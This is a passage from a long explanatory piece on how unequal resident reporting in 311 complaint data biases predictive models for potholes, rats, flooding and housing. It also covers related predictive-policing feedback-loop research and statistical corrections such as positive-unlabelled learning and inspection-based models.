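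| Only the number of complaints in each area | None; inspect a random sample | Nothing about reporting without inspections | Mistaking few complaints for few problems |

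## What unequal reporting does to a predictive model

Cities train models on 311 data so that crews can reach a problem before anyone calls about it. But these models predict complaints, so a city that follows them will send few crews to a neighbourhood that rarely complains, whatever the state of its streets.

Unequal reporting can enter a model in four ways. The label, the outcome the model learns to predict, may be a complaint even though the city wants to find problems. The inputs may include past complaints. The inspection data may cover only places where someone complained. The test data may have the same gaps as the training data, in which case testing won't reveal the error.

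### From training to dispatch

Suppose neighbourhoods A and B, with their 200 and 60 potholes, each have 1,000 blocks and at most one pothole per block. People report potholes on busy streets much more often than on quiet ones, and B has more busy streets. The table divides the same potholes and reports by street type.

| Type of block | Blocks | Potholes | Potholes with a report | Blocks with a pothole | Blocks with a report |
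|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy | 100 | 20 | 16 | 20% | 16% |
| B, busy | 400 | 24 | 20 | 6% | 5% |
| B, quiet | 600 | 36 | 4 | 6% | 0.7% |
| A, quiet | 900 | 180 | 4 | 20% | 0.4% |

A model trained to predict reports would use the last column as its scores. It would rank A's busy blocks first and A's quiet blocks last, although potholes are equally common on both. Those quiet blocks contain 176 of the 216 potholes that nobody reported.

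Suppose the city sends inspectors to the 500 top-ranked blocks. They would cover every busy block in both neighbourhoods and find eight unreported potholes. They would find about 98 if they instead inspected 500 random blocks from A's quiet streets. Kansas City's pothole repairs would shift in the same direction, though less sharply, if the city allocated them by complaints instead of street scores.

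The usual test of a model is to hold back some of the data during training and compare the predictions with it. A common score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random block with a report ranks above a random block without one, counting ties as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. If next month's reports follow the same pattern, this model will score 0.82. But its AUC for predicting which blocks actually have potholes is 0.38, worse than a random ranking.

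The first score is high because the training and test data both count A's blocks with no reports as blocks without potholes. The model could still help a city decide how many call agents to hire, since that depends on how many people will call.

### Past complaints, race and income

A model usually predicts new complaints better when past complaints are an input, because people who called last year are likely to call again. *Predictive Modeling*, a guide from The Lab @ DC, the Washington, D.C. government's research team, warns that a rat-prediction model with this input might lead the city to send inspectors only to more privileged areas. But a block with ten calls about overflowing bins probably has more food for rats, and a model without those calls may miss it.

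Removing race and income from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the label is still a report whatever the inputs are. The pothole model used neither, but if A is poorer than B, its rankings will still disadvantage poorer residents, because most of them live on quiet streets in A. Removing the neighbourhood as well would leave only the type of street, and quiet streets, which make up 90% of A's blocks and 60% of B's, would still rank last.

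PredPol, a commercial policing system, predicted crime using only the type, place and time of past crimes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran its published algorithm on police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was roughly equal across racial groups. Yet the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, because police had recorded far more drug crime in a few largely non-white, low-income areas.

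### Washington's rat model

The most informative test of a model built on 311 data comes from Washington, D.C., where Casey, Wilson and Yokum (2018), in *A Cautionary Tail*, set out to find the rat infestations that nobody reports. Requests for rat control in the city rose from 2,123 in fiscal 2015 to 5,015 in fiscal 2017. When a request arrives, inspectors search the whole block for burrows, then poison and close any they find. They found burrows on 46% of visits between August 2015 and August 2017.

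They knew that some residents call more readily than others, so they took two precautions. First, they used burrows found by inspectors as the label instead of complaints. A census block, roughly a city block, counted as positive if inspectors answering 311 requests found a burrow there within three months. Second, they left out all inputs drawn from past requests and used features that attract or shelter rats, such as dense housing, old buildings, poor alleys, sewer grates, parks and construction sites.

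The label still depended on complaints, because inspections happened only after a request. Residents of only about 3% of blocks requested rat control in a given month. More than 70% of the city's blocks had no request in the two years of training data, so they contributed no inspection results.

Casey and colleagues compared three types of model. For each month from August 2016 to August 2017, they trained the models on data from earlier months and checked each model's top 100 blocks against inspections over the next three months. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. On average, inspectors found burrows at about 74 of its top 100 blocks, compared with 56 for logistic regression, a simpler method.

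For the field test, the city's rodent control team had time for 100 extra inspections. The researchers picked blocks where the model's estimated chance of a burrow was between 50% and 90%, avoiding lower-scoring blocks to limit fruitless visits. Inspectors completed all 100 visits between 10 October and 20 November 2017, and the researchers tracked the results of ordinary 311 requests over the same weeks.

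| Model's predicted chance of a burrow | Burrows found when answering 311 requests | Burrows found on the extra inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 56% | 48% |
| 80–90% | 74% | 46% |

The model predicted the outcome of new requests fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71. In the extra inspections, the team found burrows on 48% of the blocks, and found them no more often on blocks with high predictions than on blocks with low ones.

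A model trained on inspections that follow complaints can predict the results of those inspections correctly and still be wrong about blocks overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that a city has 100 old blocks and 100 new ones, and 50 of each have burrows. On the old blocks, residents complain about 30 infested blocks and 10 clean ones, so inspectors who answer the calls find burrows 75% of the time. On the new blocks, residents complain about 30 infested blocks and 24 clean ones, so inspectors find burrows 56% of the time. The model will correctly learn that calls from old blocks are more reliable. But it will also predict more burrows on old blocks in general, even though a random inspection is equally likely to find burrows on either kind of block.

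### How much the field test proves

The field test has weaknesses of its own. Its inspectors normally enforced housing and sanitation codes and, unlike the staff who answer 311 requests, weren't certified pest controllers. Twenty-five of the 100 blocks also received a 311 request during the test, so both teams inspected them separately. The pest controllers found burrows on 16 of these blocks and the code inspectors on 14, but both teams found them on only 11, so they disagreed on eight of the 25.

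Disagreement on this scale could hide a real pattern. If the pest controllers were always right, the code inspectors found burrows on 69% of infested blocks and wrongly reported them on 33% of clean ones. A true difference of 30 percentage points between the blocks with the lowest and highest predictions would then shrink to about 11 points in the inspectors' results. Casey and colleagues had planned for about 25 blocks in each group, too few to detect a difference that small. But some of the disagreement may have arisen because one team closed the burrows before the other arrived.

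Inspection errors are a weaker explanation for why the model overpredicted burrows overall. If the predicted probabilities were spread evenly between 50% and 90%, the model predicted burrows at about 70% of the blocks. With the code inspectors' error rates, the team should still have reported burrows at about 58% of them, but it reported burrows at only 48%.

The 48% success rate was still slightly higher than the 46% for complaint-driven visits in the previous two years. Code inspectors found burrows at 34 of the 75 blocks without a request, or 45%, so the extra inspections turned up many infestations that residents hadn't reported at the time. But nobody knows whether the model helped find them, because the test had no comparison group of random blocks. If random visits would have found burrows 20% of the time, the model was useful despite its poor ranking, but if they would have found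 them 48% of the time, it added nothing.

The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict where to find rats?* reports that the rodent control team decided not to use the model for extra inspections. The team concluded that using it to sort incoming requests by their chance of success wouldn't improve its work much either.

### A housing model that failed for unknown reasons

Washington's housing-code model performed worse than its rat model, but it is weaker evidence about reporting. The Lab @ DC's *Can we predict housing code violations?* describes a model that used census, tax and permit records and past violations to select rental properties. In 2018, inspectors checked the exteriors of 260 properties that the model flagged as likely to have a violation. They found violations at 24% of them, compared with 50% in the agency's random inspections.

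The Lab @ DC suggests that a change in data entry may have made the model less accurate, or that most violations can't be seen from outside, but it couldn't determine the cause. Unequal reporting may have contributed, since the agency also inspects properties after tenants complain, and those inspections would add to the record of past violations. But the agency inspected only exteriors in the test, so the 24% may reflect what is visible from the street more than how well the model predicts violations.

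### Chicago's rodent model

Chicago judged its rodent model by a different standard and called it a success. The city launched a pilot in October 2013, according to StateTech's *Chicago Leverages 311 and Big Data to Tackle Its Rat Problems* (2014). The model used 31 types of 311 call, from vacant buildings to sick animals, to predict "where we were likely to get a rodent call", as a city official told CBS News in *City Testing Smart Technology Against Rats*. In some areas, a call about garbage predicted more rodent calls over the next seven days, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Using Predictive Analytics to Combat Rodents in Chicago*. Complaints were therefore both the model's main inputs and the outcome it predicted.

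A spokeswoman told StateTech that the pilot had improved the delivery of rodent services by 20%. The city's chief information officer told Fortune (2015) that the results were 20% more efficient than responding to calls, but neither figure measures how many rats the city had.

StateScoop's *To squash rat outbreak, D.C. turns to technology* reports that 80% of the model's predictions matched locations that crews were about to service, and 20% pointed to new ones. At one house with no history of rat complaints, the crew found what the head of rodent control described as the largest infestation ever recorded.

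Agreement with the existing work list is weak evidence, because a model that predicts calls should match a list of calls. The new sites are more interesting, but to judge them the city would need to count how many had rats and compare this with random sites, rather than rely on one spectacular house.

Data-Smart City Solutions also mentions a 15% drop in requests for rodent control. The model can't have caused it, because the City of Chicago's *Chicago Department of Streets and Sanitation Crews Increase Preventive Rodent Baiting* (2013) had announced the drop in July, three months before the pilot began, alongside a 30% increase in preventive baiting. Fewer requests could also mean that people had stopped calling.

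Chicago kept using predictions for a time, and targeted more than 4,000 locations this way in 2015, according to Route Fifty's *Here’s How Chicago Is Ramping Up Its Fight Against Rats* (2016). By 2023–24, the programme was based on complaints. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DSS’s Rat Abatement Program* (2026) found that the rodent bureau did not monitor the causes of infestations over time or evaluate whether its work was effective. WTTW reported that the bureau handled complaints in the order they arrived, so it could respond to a single rat sighting before a whole infested building. The department says it has since made improvements and has agreed to expand its surveys.

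Washington's model predicted the results of new requests well, so it would probably have passed Chicago's test. Without inspections of random or unreported sites, nobody can tell whether Chicago's model would have passed Washington's test.

### Three feedback loops

An inaccurate prediction wastes a visit, and it can do lasting damage if the results of that visit become training data. This can happen through three feedback loops.

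The simplest feedback loop needs no model, only inspections that follow complaints. Each month, inspectors confirm 20 reported potholes in A and 24 in B. After three months, the inspection records show 60 and 72. An analyst who compares these records with the complaints will find perfect agreement and may conclude that the complaints are accurate. The ratio between A and B stays the same, so this loop does not widen the gap.

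A second loop begins when a city uses a model to decide where to inspect, then retrains it on what inspectors find. Suppose the numbers of potholes and reports in A and B stay the same from month to month, and the city can inspect 100 more blocks, chosen at random from those without a report. Inspectors find a pothole on about 18% of these blocks in A and 4% in B. The table compares three ways of dividing the inspections between A and B.

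| How the city divides 100 extra inspections | Month 1 (A / B) | Month 2 (A / B) | Month 3 (A / B) | Unreported potholes found in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the neighbourhood with more recorded potholes so far | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 11 |
| In proportion to recorded potholes so far | 45 / 55 | 49 / 51 | 50 / 50 | 32 |
| Equally in month 1, then all where inspectors find more per visit | 50 / 50 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 48 |

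Under the first rule, B starts with 24 recorded potholes to A's 20, so all the inspectors go to B. They find a few more potholes there each month, and B's lead grows from 4 to 27. Residents' reports account for 16 of the 27 and the extra inspections for 11. No inspectors visit A, so nothing can correct the mistake.

Sharing the inspections in proportion to the records narrows the gap because inspectors do visit A and find many potholes there, but it does so slowly. By the third month, A still gets only half the inspections, although it has 83% of the unreported potholes. The third rule works much better because it compares the number of potholes found per visit, which depends on the state of the streets and not on how often people call.

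Repairs would weaken the first rule's loop over time if potholes opened more slowly than in this example, because B has only 36 unreported potholes at once and crews would eventually run out of them.

In the third loop, residents who get a quick repair may report more, and those whose requests go unanswered may give up. Suppose good service in B raises its reporting probability from 40% to 50% and then 60%, while poor service in A lowers its probability from 10% to 8% and then 6%. If the number of potholes in each stays the same, B's reports rise from 24 to 30 and then 36, while A's fall from 20 to 16 and then 12. A's share of the reports drops from 45% to 25%, and a model trained on them will assign even fewer crews there.

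This loop can also help A. If the city starts repairing A's streets properly and the reporting probability there doubles to 20%, reports will rise from 20 to 40. An official who treats complaints as a measure of conditions would think A's streets were getting worse. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of policing in Bolivia, avoids this mistake by tracking crimes and reports separately. Greater trust in institutions makes the simulated victims more likely to report, so a reform can increase police records even if crime doesn't rise.

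The evidence from San Francisco and Boston on how residents react to good and bad service is consistent with this loop, but no one has measured how much the effect grows over several rounds of a model's predictions.

### How the policing models work

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known mathematical account of the second loop. It models one officer and two areas using an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of the areas. Every day, someone draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer discovers a crime, someone adds another ball of that area's colour.

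Suppose each area starts with 50 balls, and a visit discovers a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% in the second. The chance that the next new ball belongs to the second area is:

(0.11 × 50) ÷ (0.10 × 50 + 0.11 × 50) = 52.4%

The second area's share of the balls will therefore tend to rise above 50%, which brings more visits and raises its share further. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share eventually approaches 100%, even though the two crime rates are almost the same. If the rates are exactly equal, the long-run split depends on the starting balls and on chance.

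Reports from the public weaken this effect because they arrive regardless of where the officer is sent. For the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, allocating visits by the estimated true rates would send the officer to the busier one 56.7% of the time. If the urn model uses only discovered crimes, that share approaches 100%. If reports have the same weight as discoveries, the paper's formula gives about 60%.

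To remove the remaining error, Ensign and colleagues give less weight to discoveries from places that get more visits. If the officer spends 90% of days in one area, the city randomly discards 90% of the discoveries from there and 10% of those from the other area. This corrects for unequal visits in much the same way as counting potholes per inspection.

Their calculation assumes that the public reports crimes at the true rate in both areas, and they warn that the correction may fail if this assumption is false. It is often false for 311 data. Correcting for where inspectors went would not account for the 180 potholes in A that residents didn't report.

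### When victims' reports are the only data

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studies a model that learns only from victims' reports. Patrols have no effect on the data, so the situation is closer to a complaint log. The paper simulates crime in Bogotá using a survey of about 10,000 residents, in which the share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across districts.

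"The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems" (2021) simulates crime in Bogotá and tests a model that chooses the 50 one-kilometre squares with the most predicted crime each day. Trained on all crimes, the model chose about the right number of squares in each district. Trained on reported crimes alone, it chose 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén, which had the highest share of crime victims and the lowest reporting rate. In Kennedy, where victims reported more, it chose 126.1%. A simple moving average of past reports produced similar errors, so the complexity of the model was not the cause.

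The error also meant that a square in the Rafael Uribe Uribe district needed, on average, 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to make the list. Similarly, a neighbourhood that reports few of its potholes could need far more of them than other neighbourhoods before a crew arrives.

This result applies more directly to 311 than the urn model does, because residents file most complaints and a ranking can be wrong without any feedback. But city employees also file many requests, as in Lowell. If the city uses a model to decide where those employees work and later trains it on what they log, the urn model's feedback loop applies as well.

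Some parts of the policing studies don't apply to 311 data. A crew that fills a pothole removes the problem, whereas crime rates in the urn model never change. Needless police attention can also harm the people it falls on, while a needless road inspection wastes an hour.

The bias does not always run in the same direction. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, and some models sent more officers to White neighbourhoods. Ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes, also suffered from feedback. The predictive models were fairer and more accurate than hot-spot policing on average over the 300 days, but their bias grew faster.

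### Measured harm and simulated harm

Most of the evidence for feedback comes from simulations. Lum and Isaac added an assumed 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, and its predictions became increasingly concentrated in those places. The Markup (2021) points out that their study didn't use PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent tests are rare because vendors don't release their data. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied to critics that reports from citizens can create the same problem as arrests if some areas report less.

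Results from field trials are less alarming, though the trials measured other things. Semsar and colleagues describe a Los Angeles trial that compared days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with days when human analysts did. It found no significant racial difference in arrests, but it didn't follow the effect of retraining over a long period. In a Pittsburgh trial cited by Akpinar and colleagues, police made four arrests during 20,000 hot-spot patrols. At that rate, patrol arrests would add almost nothing to the training data, so the 20% increase in Oakland may be unrealistic for some kinds of policing.

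In Washington, a 311 model's predictions were measured and found to fail, but the city didn't adopt the model, so no neighbourhood lost service because of it. Chicago's audit showed that the city couldn't tell whether a service was reaching the worst-affected residents because it relied on complaints, a problem that can arise without a predictive model. The claim that a deployed 311 model has left particular neighbourhoods with more rats or potholes is still an inference from the mechanism and the simulations.

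Developers of recent models know about the problem, but their tests still need care. Aldridge and colleagues, who described a New York buildings system in 2026, proposed a correction that would favour the places that complain most. A Boston rodent model presented by MIT Sloan takes a better approach. It uses a measure of reporting bias as an input, and learns from violations and proactive inspections as well as from places assumed to have no rats. On data from summer 2024, 72% of the places it flagged counted as having rats (its precision).

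That figure depends partly on the assumed absences. Suppose the model flags 100 places. At 72 of them, there is a recorded violation or an inspection that found rats, and the developers assumed the other 28 had no rats. If inspectors found rats at 14 of those 28, the true precision would be 86%. Precision also depends on how many assumed absences the developers include in the test. If they doubled that number and the model flagged the same share, it would flag 56 assumed absences instead of 28. Precision would fall to 56%, even though neither the model nor Boston's rat population had changed.

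## Correcting a model for unequal reporting

A city that knows the reporting probability can estimate the true number of problems by dividing the number reported by that probability. Neighbourhood A has 20 reported potholes and a reporting probability of 10%, so the estimate is 20 ÷ 0.10, or 200. Neighbourhood B has 24 reported potholes and a probability of 40%, so the estimate is 60. Both estimates match the true numbers, and A moves from second place to first. Kansas City's adjusted repair rule is similar but uses a ratio of expected to actual complaints instead of a probability.

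The hard part is estimating the probability that a pothole gets reported. If an analyst wrongly assumes 20% for A, the estimate falls to 100 potholes, and at 5% it rises to 400. The estimate equals the true number multiplied by the true probability and divided by the assumed one, so an error of the same number of percentage points distorts the estimate most where reporting is rarest. Setting the probability five percentage points too low adds 200 potholes in A but only about nine in B.

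Mistakes of this size are likely. In the earlier example of random inspections, visiting a tenth of the blocks left a plausible range of 3% to 30% for A's reporting probability, so its 20 reports could represent 67 to 667 potholes. Visiting half the blocks would narrow A's range to 118 to 333 potholes and B's to 41 to 96. The city still wouldn't know how many potholes A has, but it could be fairly confident that A has more than B.

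Dividing by the reporting probability also magnifies random variation. Even with the correct probability, the number of reported potholes in A would typically vary by about 4.2 from month to month, and dividing by 0.10 would make the estimated total vary by about 42.

Using a single reporting probability for a whole neighbourhood can also give the right total but send crews to the wrong streets. The table shows the reports from each type of block divided by the neighbourhood's overall reporting probability.

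| Type of block | Potholes that exist | Potholes with a report | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, busy | 20 | 16 | 160 |
| A, quiet | 180 | 4 | 40 |
| B, busy | 24 | 20 | 50 |
| B, quiet | 36 | 4 | 10 |

The totals of 200 and 60 are correct, but the correction puts 160 potholes on A's 100 busy blocks, which can have at most one each in this example. A block with no reports also always gets an estimate of zero, because zero divided by any probability is zero. To find unreported potholes, a model has to learn from similar blocks, using a reporting probability that varies with the factors that affect whether people report.

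### Positive-unlabelled learning

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in other fields under the name positive-unlabelled learning. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor.

The simplest methods assume that every problem has the same chance, c, of being reported. Then, for any block:

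chance of a report = c × chance of a problem

If every problem has the same chance c of being reported, a model trained on reports gives scores that are too low by the same factor everywhere. Its ranking is still correct, and dividing its scores by c gives the true chance of a problem. If this assumption held for 311 data, a city could use an ordinary complaint model to choose where to inspect.

Bekker and Davis show that the ranking also holds under one kind of unequal reporting, in which people are more likely to report a problem in places where problems are more likely. The pothole example does not meet this condition. Potholes are more common on A's quiet blocks than on B's busy blocks (20% of blocks compared with 6%), but residents report only 2% of the potholes on A's quiet blocks and 83% of those on B's busy blocks.

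*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) corrects for unequal reporting by giving each report a weight. If a problem has probability e of being reported, each report counts as 1/e problems. For each report, the method also subtracts 1/e − 1 from the count of places without a problem, to keep the total number of places the same.

Suppose every pothole in A had the same 10% chance of being reported. Of the 1,000 blocks, 20 have a report and 980 don't. Weighting counts each block with a report as ten blocks with potholes, for a total of 200. It also subtracts nine blocks from the 980 for each report, leaving 800 without potholes. Both numbers are correct, although nobody knows which of the blocks without reports have the other 180 potholes. A model trained on the weighted data can then learn which features are associated with potholes and use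 them to make predictions for blocks with no reports.

An error in the assumed reporting probability biases the model. Bekker and colleagues show that the bias is proportional to 1 − e/ê, where e is the true probability and ê is the assumed one. If the true probability is 10%, this factor is 0.5 when the analyst assumes 20% and −1 when the analyst assumes 5%. Halving the probability therefore produces twice as much bias as doubling it, and makes the model greatly overestimate how common potholes are.

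### What the complaint log can't supply

Bekker and colleagues confirm that a model can't learn these probabilities from the log alone, for the same reason that an analyst couldn't use monthly counts to separate the number of potholes from the chance of a report. The analyst has to add an outside fact or an assumption.

The most direct way to estimate the reporting probability is to inspect a small random sample of blocks. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) recommends a small random sample for estimating the share of true positives when expert knowledge can't provide it. If inspectors find potholes on 20% of a neighborhood's blocks and residents have reported them on 2%, the reporting probability is 10%.

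Another option is to estimate the reporting rate in places where a problem is almost certain. Suppose a utility company has just dug up 50 streets and left a hole in each. If residents report five of the holes, the reporting rate on those streets is 10%. The analyst has to assume that residents report other potholes equally often, although a fresh trench may be more noticeable than a hole that has grown slowly for a year.

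A third option is to assume that some features affect whether a problem occurs but not whether people report it, such as a building's age and shape in the heating model. Bekker and colleagues fit the models of problems and reporting together, using the same expectation-maximisation procedure as the heating study. As that study showed, the result can depend heavily on which features go into which model.

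*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses proxies, which are measurements that vary with true conditions but not with reporting habits. Its main example is official records of disaster losses, with sensor readings as the proxy. The method estimates conditions from the proxies alone, then compares the recorded losses of places with similar conditions and attributes the difference to reporting.

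For complaints, this could show how much lower A's reporting rate is than B's, but the basic version also assumes that some places have accurate records. Even in B, where reporting is better, 60% of potholes go unreported. A model that treated B's records as complete would adjust A's counts to match B's reporting rate and still leave most potholes in both neighbourhoods uncounted.

### Flooded neighbours

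If residents report flooding in most of the tracts around one with no reports, that tract is probably flooded too. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* uses this idea to correct for underreporting, with a model that ecologists developed to map animals they can't always detect.

The first of its two equations gives the chance that a tract is flooded:

chance of flooding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(θ₀ + θ₁S)))

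Here S is the number of neighbouring tracts that are flooded minus the number that are dry. θ₀ sets how common flooding is overall, and θ₁ sets how strongly neighbours resemble each other. The second equation gives the chance, ψ, that someone reports a flood if there is one:

log(ψ ÷ (1 − ψ)) = α₀ + α₁x₁ + … + α₆x₆

The six x's are the tract's population, median age, median income, and shares of college graduates, white residents and owner-occupied homes. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood in a dry tract.

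For Hurricane Ida, which hit New York in September 2021, the estimate of θ₁ was 0.15. If θ₀ were −0.3, a tract with six flooded neighbours would have a 77% chance of being flooded before accounting for its own reports. If nobody there reported a flood, the chance would fall to 70% where residents report 30% of floods, but to 40% where they report 80%. With six dry neighbours, the chance before accounting for reports would be 8%.

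The neighbours' states are also uncertain, so the computer repeatedly redraws every tract's state and the coefficients, each time using the current values of everything else. The share of draws in which a tract is flooded is its estimated chance of flooding.

Without clustering, neighbouring tracts would provide no information, and the model could not distinguish dry tracts from flooded ones that filed no reports. The researchers therefore started by assuming that θ₁ is probably positive. This is sensible for floods but much less so for broken boilers, since a cold building may stand next to a warm one.

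### What the Hurricane Ida test found

Agostini, Pierson and Garg divided the city into 2,221 census tracts. They trained the model on reports from roughly the first four hours of the storm, when 177 tracts had at least one report of a flooded street. They then tested it on reports from the rest of the week, when 346 tracts had at least one.

They compared two versions of the model, one in which the reporting probability varied with the six features and one in which it was the same everywhere. They also tested two simpler methods. One scored each tract by the share of neighbouring tracts with reports, and the other used a Gaussian process, a standard technique for smoothing data across a map. In separate simulations, they generated artificial floods and reports on the real map of New York, so that they knew which tracts without reports were flooded.

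| Model | AUC for later reports after Ida | AUC for unreported floods in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting varies with the six features | 0.680 | 0.642 |
| Same reporting probability everywhere | 0.682 | 0.520 |
| Share of neighbours that reported | 0.647 | 0.513 |
| Gaussian process | 0.629 | 0.501 |

Both versions of the model predicted later reports better than the simpler methods did. Letting reporting vary made the predicted probabilities slightly more accurate, but it didn't improve the ranking of tracts, since 0.680 and 0.682 are statistically indistinguishable.

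The two versions would nevertheless send inspectors to different places. When each picked 100 tracts from those with no reports, the version that assumes equal reporting chose areas with fewer non-white residents and fewer people without a high school diploma. The other version's picks were demographically closer to the full set of tracts with no reports. A city comparing the two by AUC alone would see no difference.

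Nobody observed the true flooding, so it is unclear which list was better. Later reports can't settle it, because they have the same gaps as the earlier ones. In the simulations, the version with varying reporting was clearly better at finding unreported floods, but the researchers had generated that data from the same equations the model uses. This result confirms that the method works if its assumptions are true, but it doesn't test whether they are true of New York.

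Matching the population is a weak test of accuracy, since flooding depends on drainage and elevation. The Gaussian process also came close to matching the population, but the researchers explain that it did so by picking tracts almost at random.

### When a real hazard looks like better reporting

Across Ida and two other storms combined, the model estimates that reporting rates for white residents are on average 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These estimates depend on the strong assumption that every tract has the same underlying chance of flooding, apart from the influence of its neighbours. The model includes residents' characteristics only in its equation for reporting.

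The researchers found a case where this assumption produced a misleading result. When they used one characteristic at a time, people in densely populated tracts appeared less likely to report floods, even though more people there can see each flood. They explain that dense tracts tend to be small, so they have less land that could flood. Since the flooding equation couldn't account for land area, the model treated the larger tracts' extra floods as greater willingness to report. The effect didn't appear when they replaced tracts with rectangles of nearly equal size.

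The racial gaps could contain the same kind of error. If tracts with more white residents had worse drains or lower ground, the model would overestimate how often their residents reported flooding. The gaps had the same direction in all three storms, but this doesn't rule out the error, because the drains and the ground were largely the same each time. The dashcam study of the September 2023 storm is better evidence of a racial gap in reporting, because it found a similar gap using photographs.

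### Combining complaints with inspections

Inspections remove much of the guesswork because they record conditions whether or not people complained. Balachandar and colleagues combined 9,615,863 complaints with 1,041,415 inspection ratings. The ratings cover five of the 139 types of problem: streets, parks, rats, food businesses and businesses that the consumer-protection agency inspects. A table in the paper's appendix lists only about 386,000 ratings, perhaps because the researchers merged ratings for the same building or block before counting them.

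Their model is a graph neural network, a type of machine-learning model for data with connections, such as a map of neighbouring tracts. It describes each tract by a list of 50 numbers, which it calculates partly from the tract's neighbours, and each type of problem by another list of 50. Multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results gives the predicted rating for that problem in that tract. A higher rating means better conditions. A second equation predicts whether anyone will complain:

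chance of a report = σ(α × rating + θ₁x₁ + … + θ₆x₆)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The x's are six characteristics of the tract, including income, education and the share of white residents. The coefficient α measures how much reporting depends on actual conditions, and the θ's measure how much it depends on these characteristics.

What the model puts into this equation depends on the available inspections:

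| Available inspections | Example | Rating used | Coefficients used |
|---|---|---|---|
| This place has a rating for this problem | A street that inspectors have rated | The actual rating | Those for this type of problem |
| Only other places or times have one | A street without a rating | The predicted rating | Those for this type, learned where ratings exist |
| This type of problem has no ratings anywhere | Noise from a neighbour | The predicted rating | The average for the five rated types |

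In the first case, the model can compare conditions with complaints directly, then apply what it has learned to the second case. In the third, it has no data on how readily people report that type of problem, so it uses an average from the rated types.

Training means adjusting the model to make its loss, a measure of total error, as small as possible. The loss has four parts:

loss = report errors where there is no rating + γ₁ × report errors where there is a rating + γ₂ × rating errors + γ₃ × size of the predicted ratings where there is no real one

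The first two parts penalise wrong predictions about complaints, especially confident ones. The third is the squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. The fourth discourages extreme predictions where there is no inspection to check them against. For the main results, Balachandar and colleagues set the three weights to 20, 1 and one millionth.

### When inspections are enough

The researchers trained the model on 18 months of data and tested it on the next six months, repeating this for 13 overlapping two-year periods. They also tested one version without the ratings and another without the complaints. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and what inspectors and residents later recorded.

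| Training data | Correlation with later ratings | Correlation with later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and inspections | 0.530 | 0.24 |
| Inspections only | 0.522 | Not applicable |
| Complaints only (the reports-only model) | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The reports-only model was more than twice as good at predicting complaints and about five times worse at predicting conditions. A city that tested both models on future complaints would therefore choose the wrong one for inspections. The actual complaints in the test period had a correlation of only 0.018 with the ratings, so even a perfect forecast of complaints would have been almost useless for finding the worst conditions.

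Adding complaints to a full set of inspections made almost no difference, and the gap between 0.530 and 0.522 is well within the margin of error. Complaints helped only when the researchers removed most of the ratings, and then mainly for rats. With very few rat inspections, the inspections-only model did little better than chance, while the combined model's predictions still tracked real conditions. For the other four types, complaints were too poor a guide to add much.

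A city that rates every street once a year can therefore predict street conditions from the ratings alone. A health department with few rat inspections may improve its predictions by adding complaints, but given the Washington field test, it should check this locally. In either case, the predictions suit a long-term inspection plan better than daily dispatch, because the model gives each tract a single rating per problem for the whole period, so it can't detect a pothole that opened last week.

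The results are least certain for the 134 types of problem with no ratings. In simulations, applying the average coefficients from the rated types improved predictions for unrated types, but the simulated residents behaved as the model assumes. Real people may decide whether to report a noisy neighbour quite differently from how they decide about a dirty restaurant. A harder test would withhold all the real rat ratings and try to predict them from the other four rated types.

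The estimated coefficients also show that complaints follow conditions only loosely. The odds of a report were 22% higher when the rating was one standard deviation worse, and 19% higher when income was one standard deviation higher and conditions were the same.

### Working backwards from reports to problems

A city that uses complaints to estimate the underlying problems is inferring causes from effects, the reverse of most prediction. Researchers call this anti-causal learning. In *Multi-Task Anti-Causal Learning for Reconstructing Urban Events from Residents' Reports*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) first train a model of how problems lead to reports, then run it in reverse to estimate the problems from the reports.

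The forward model uses the number of problems in a tract and 22 facts about its residents, such as income, education and internet access, to calculate five hidden variables for reporting preferences, which in turn determine the number of reports. To work backwards, the computer starts with a guess about the problems and preferences, then adjusts both until they explain the actual reports while staying plausible for that kind of tract. Many combinations could produce the same reports, so the computer uses the one that best fits the patterns learned in training.

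Zhou and colleagues trained one model on three types of problem at once. They assumed that income or education affects people's willingness to report in much the same way for each type, but that the response to the problem itself differs. The data were monthly counts of parking violations and unsanitary conditions in 322 Manhattan tracts in 2023, and of abandoned properties in 88 areas of Newark, New Jersey, from January 2019 to May 2021. The table shows the average error in standardised units, where lower is better.

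| Problem | New model | Flood model | Best of the other three rivals | New model trained on this problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking violations | 0.297 | 0.444 | 0.324 | 0.369 |
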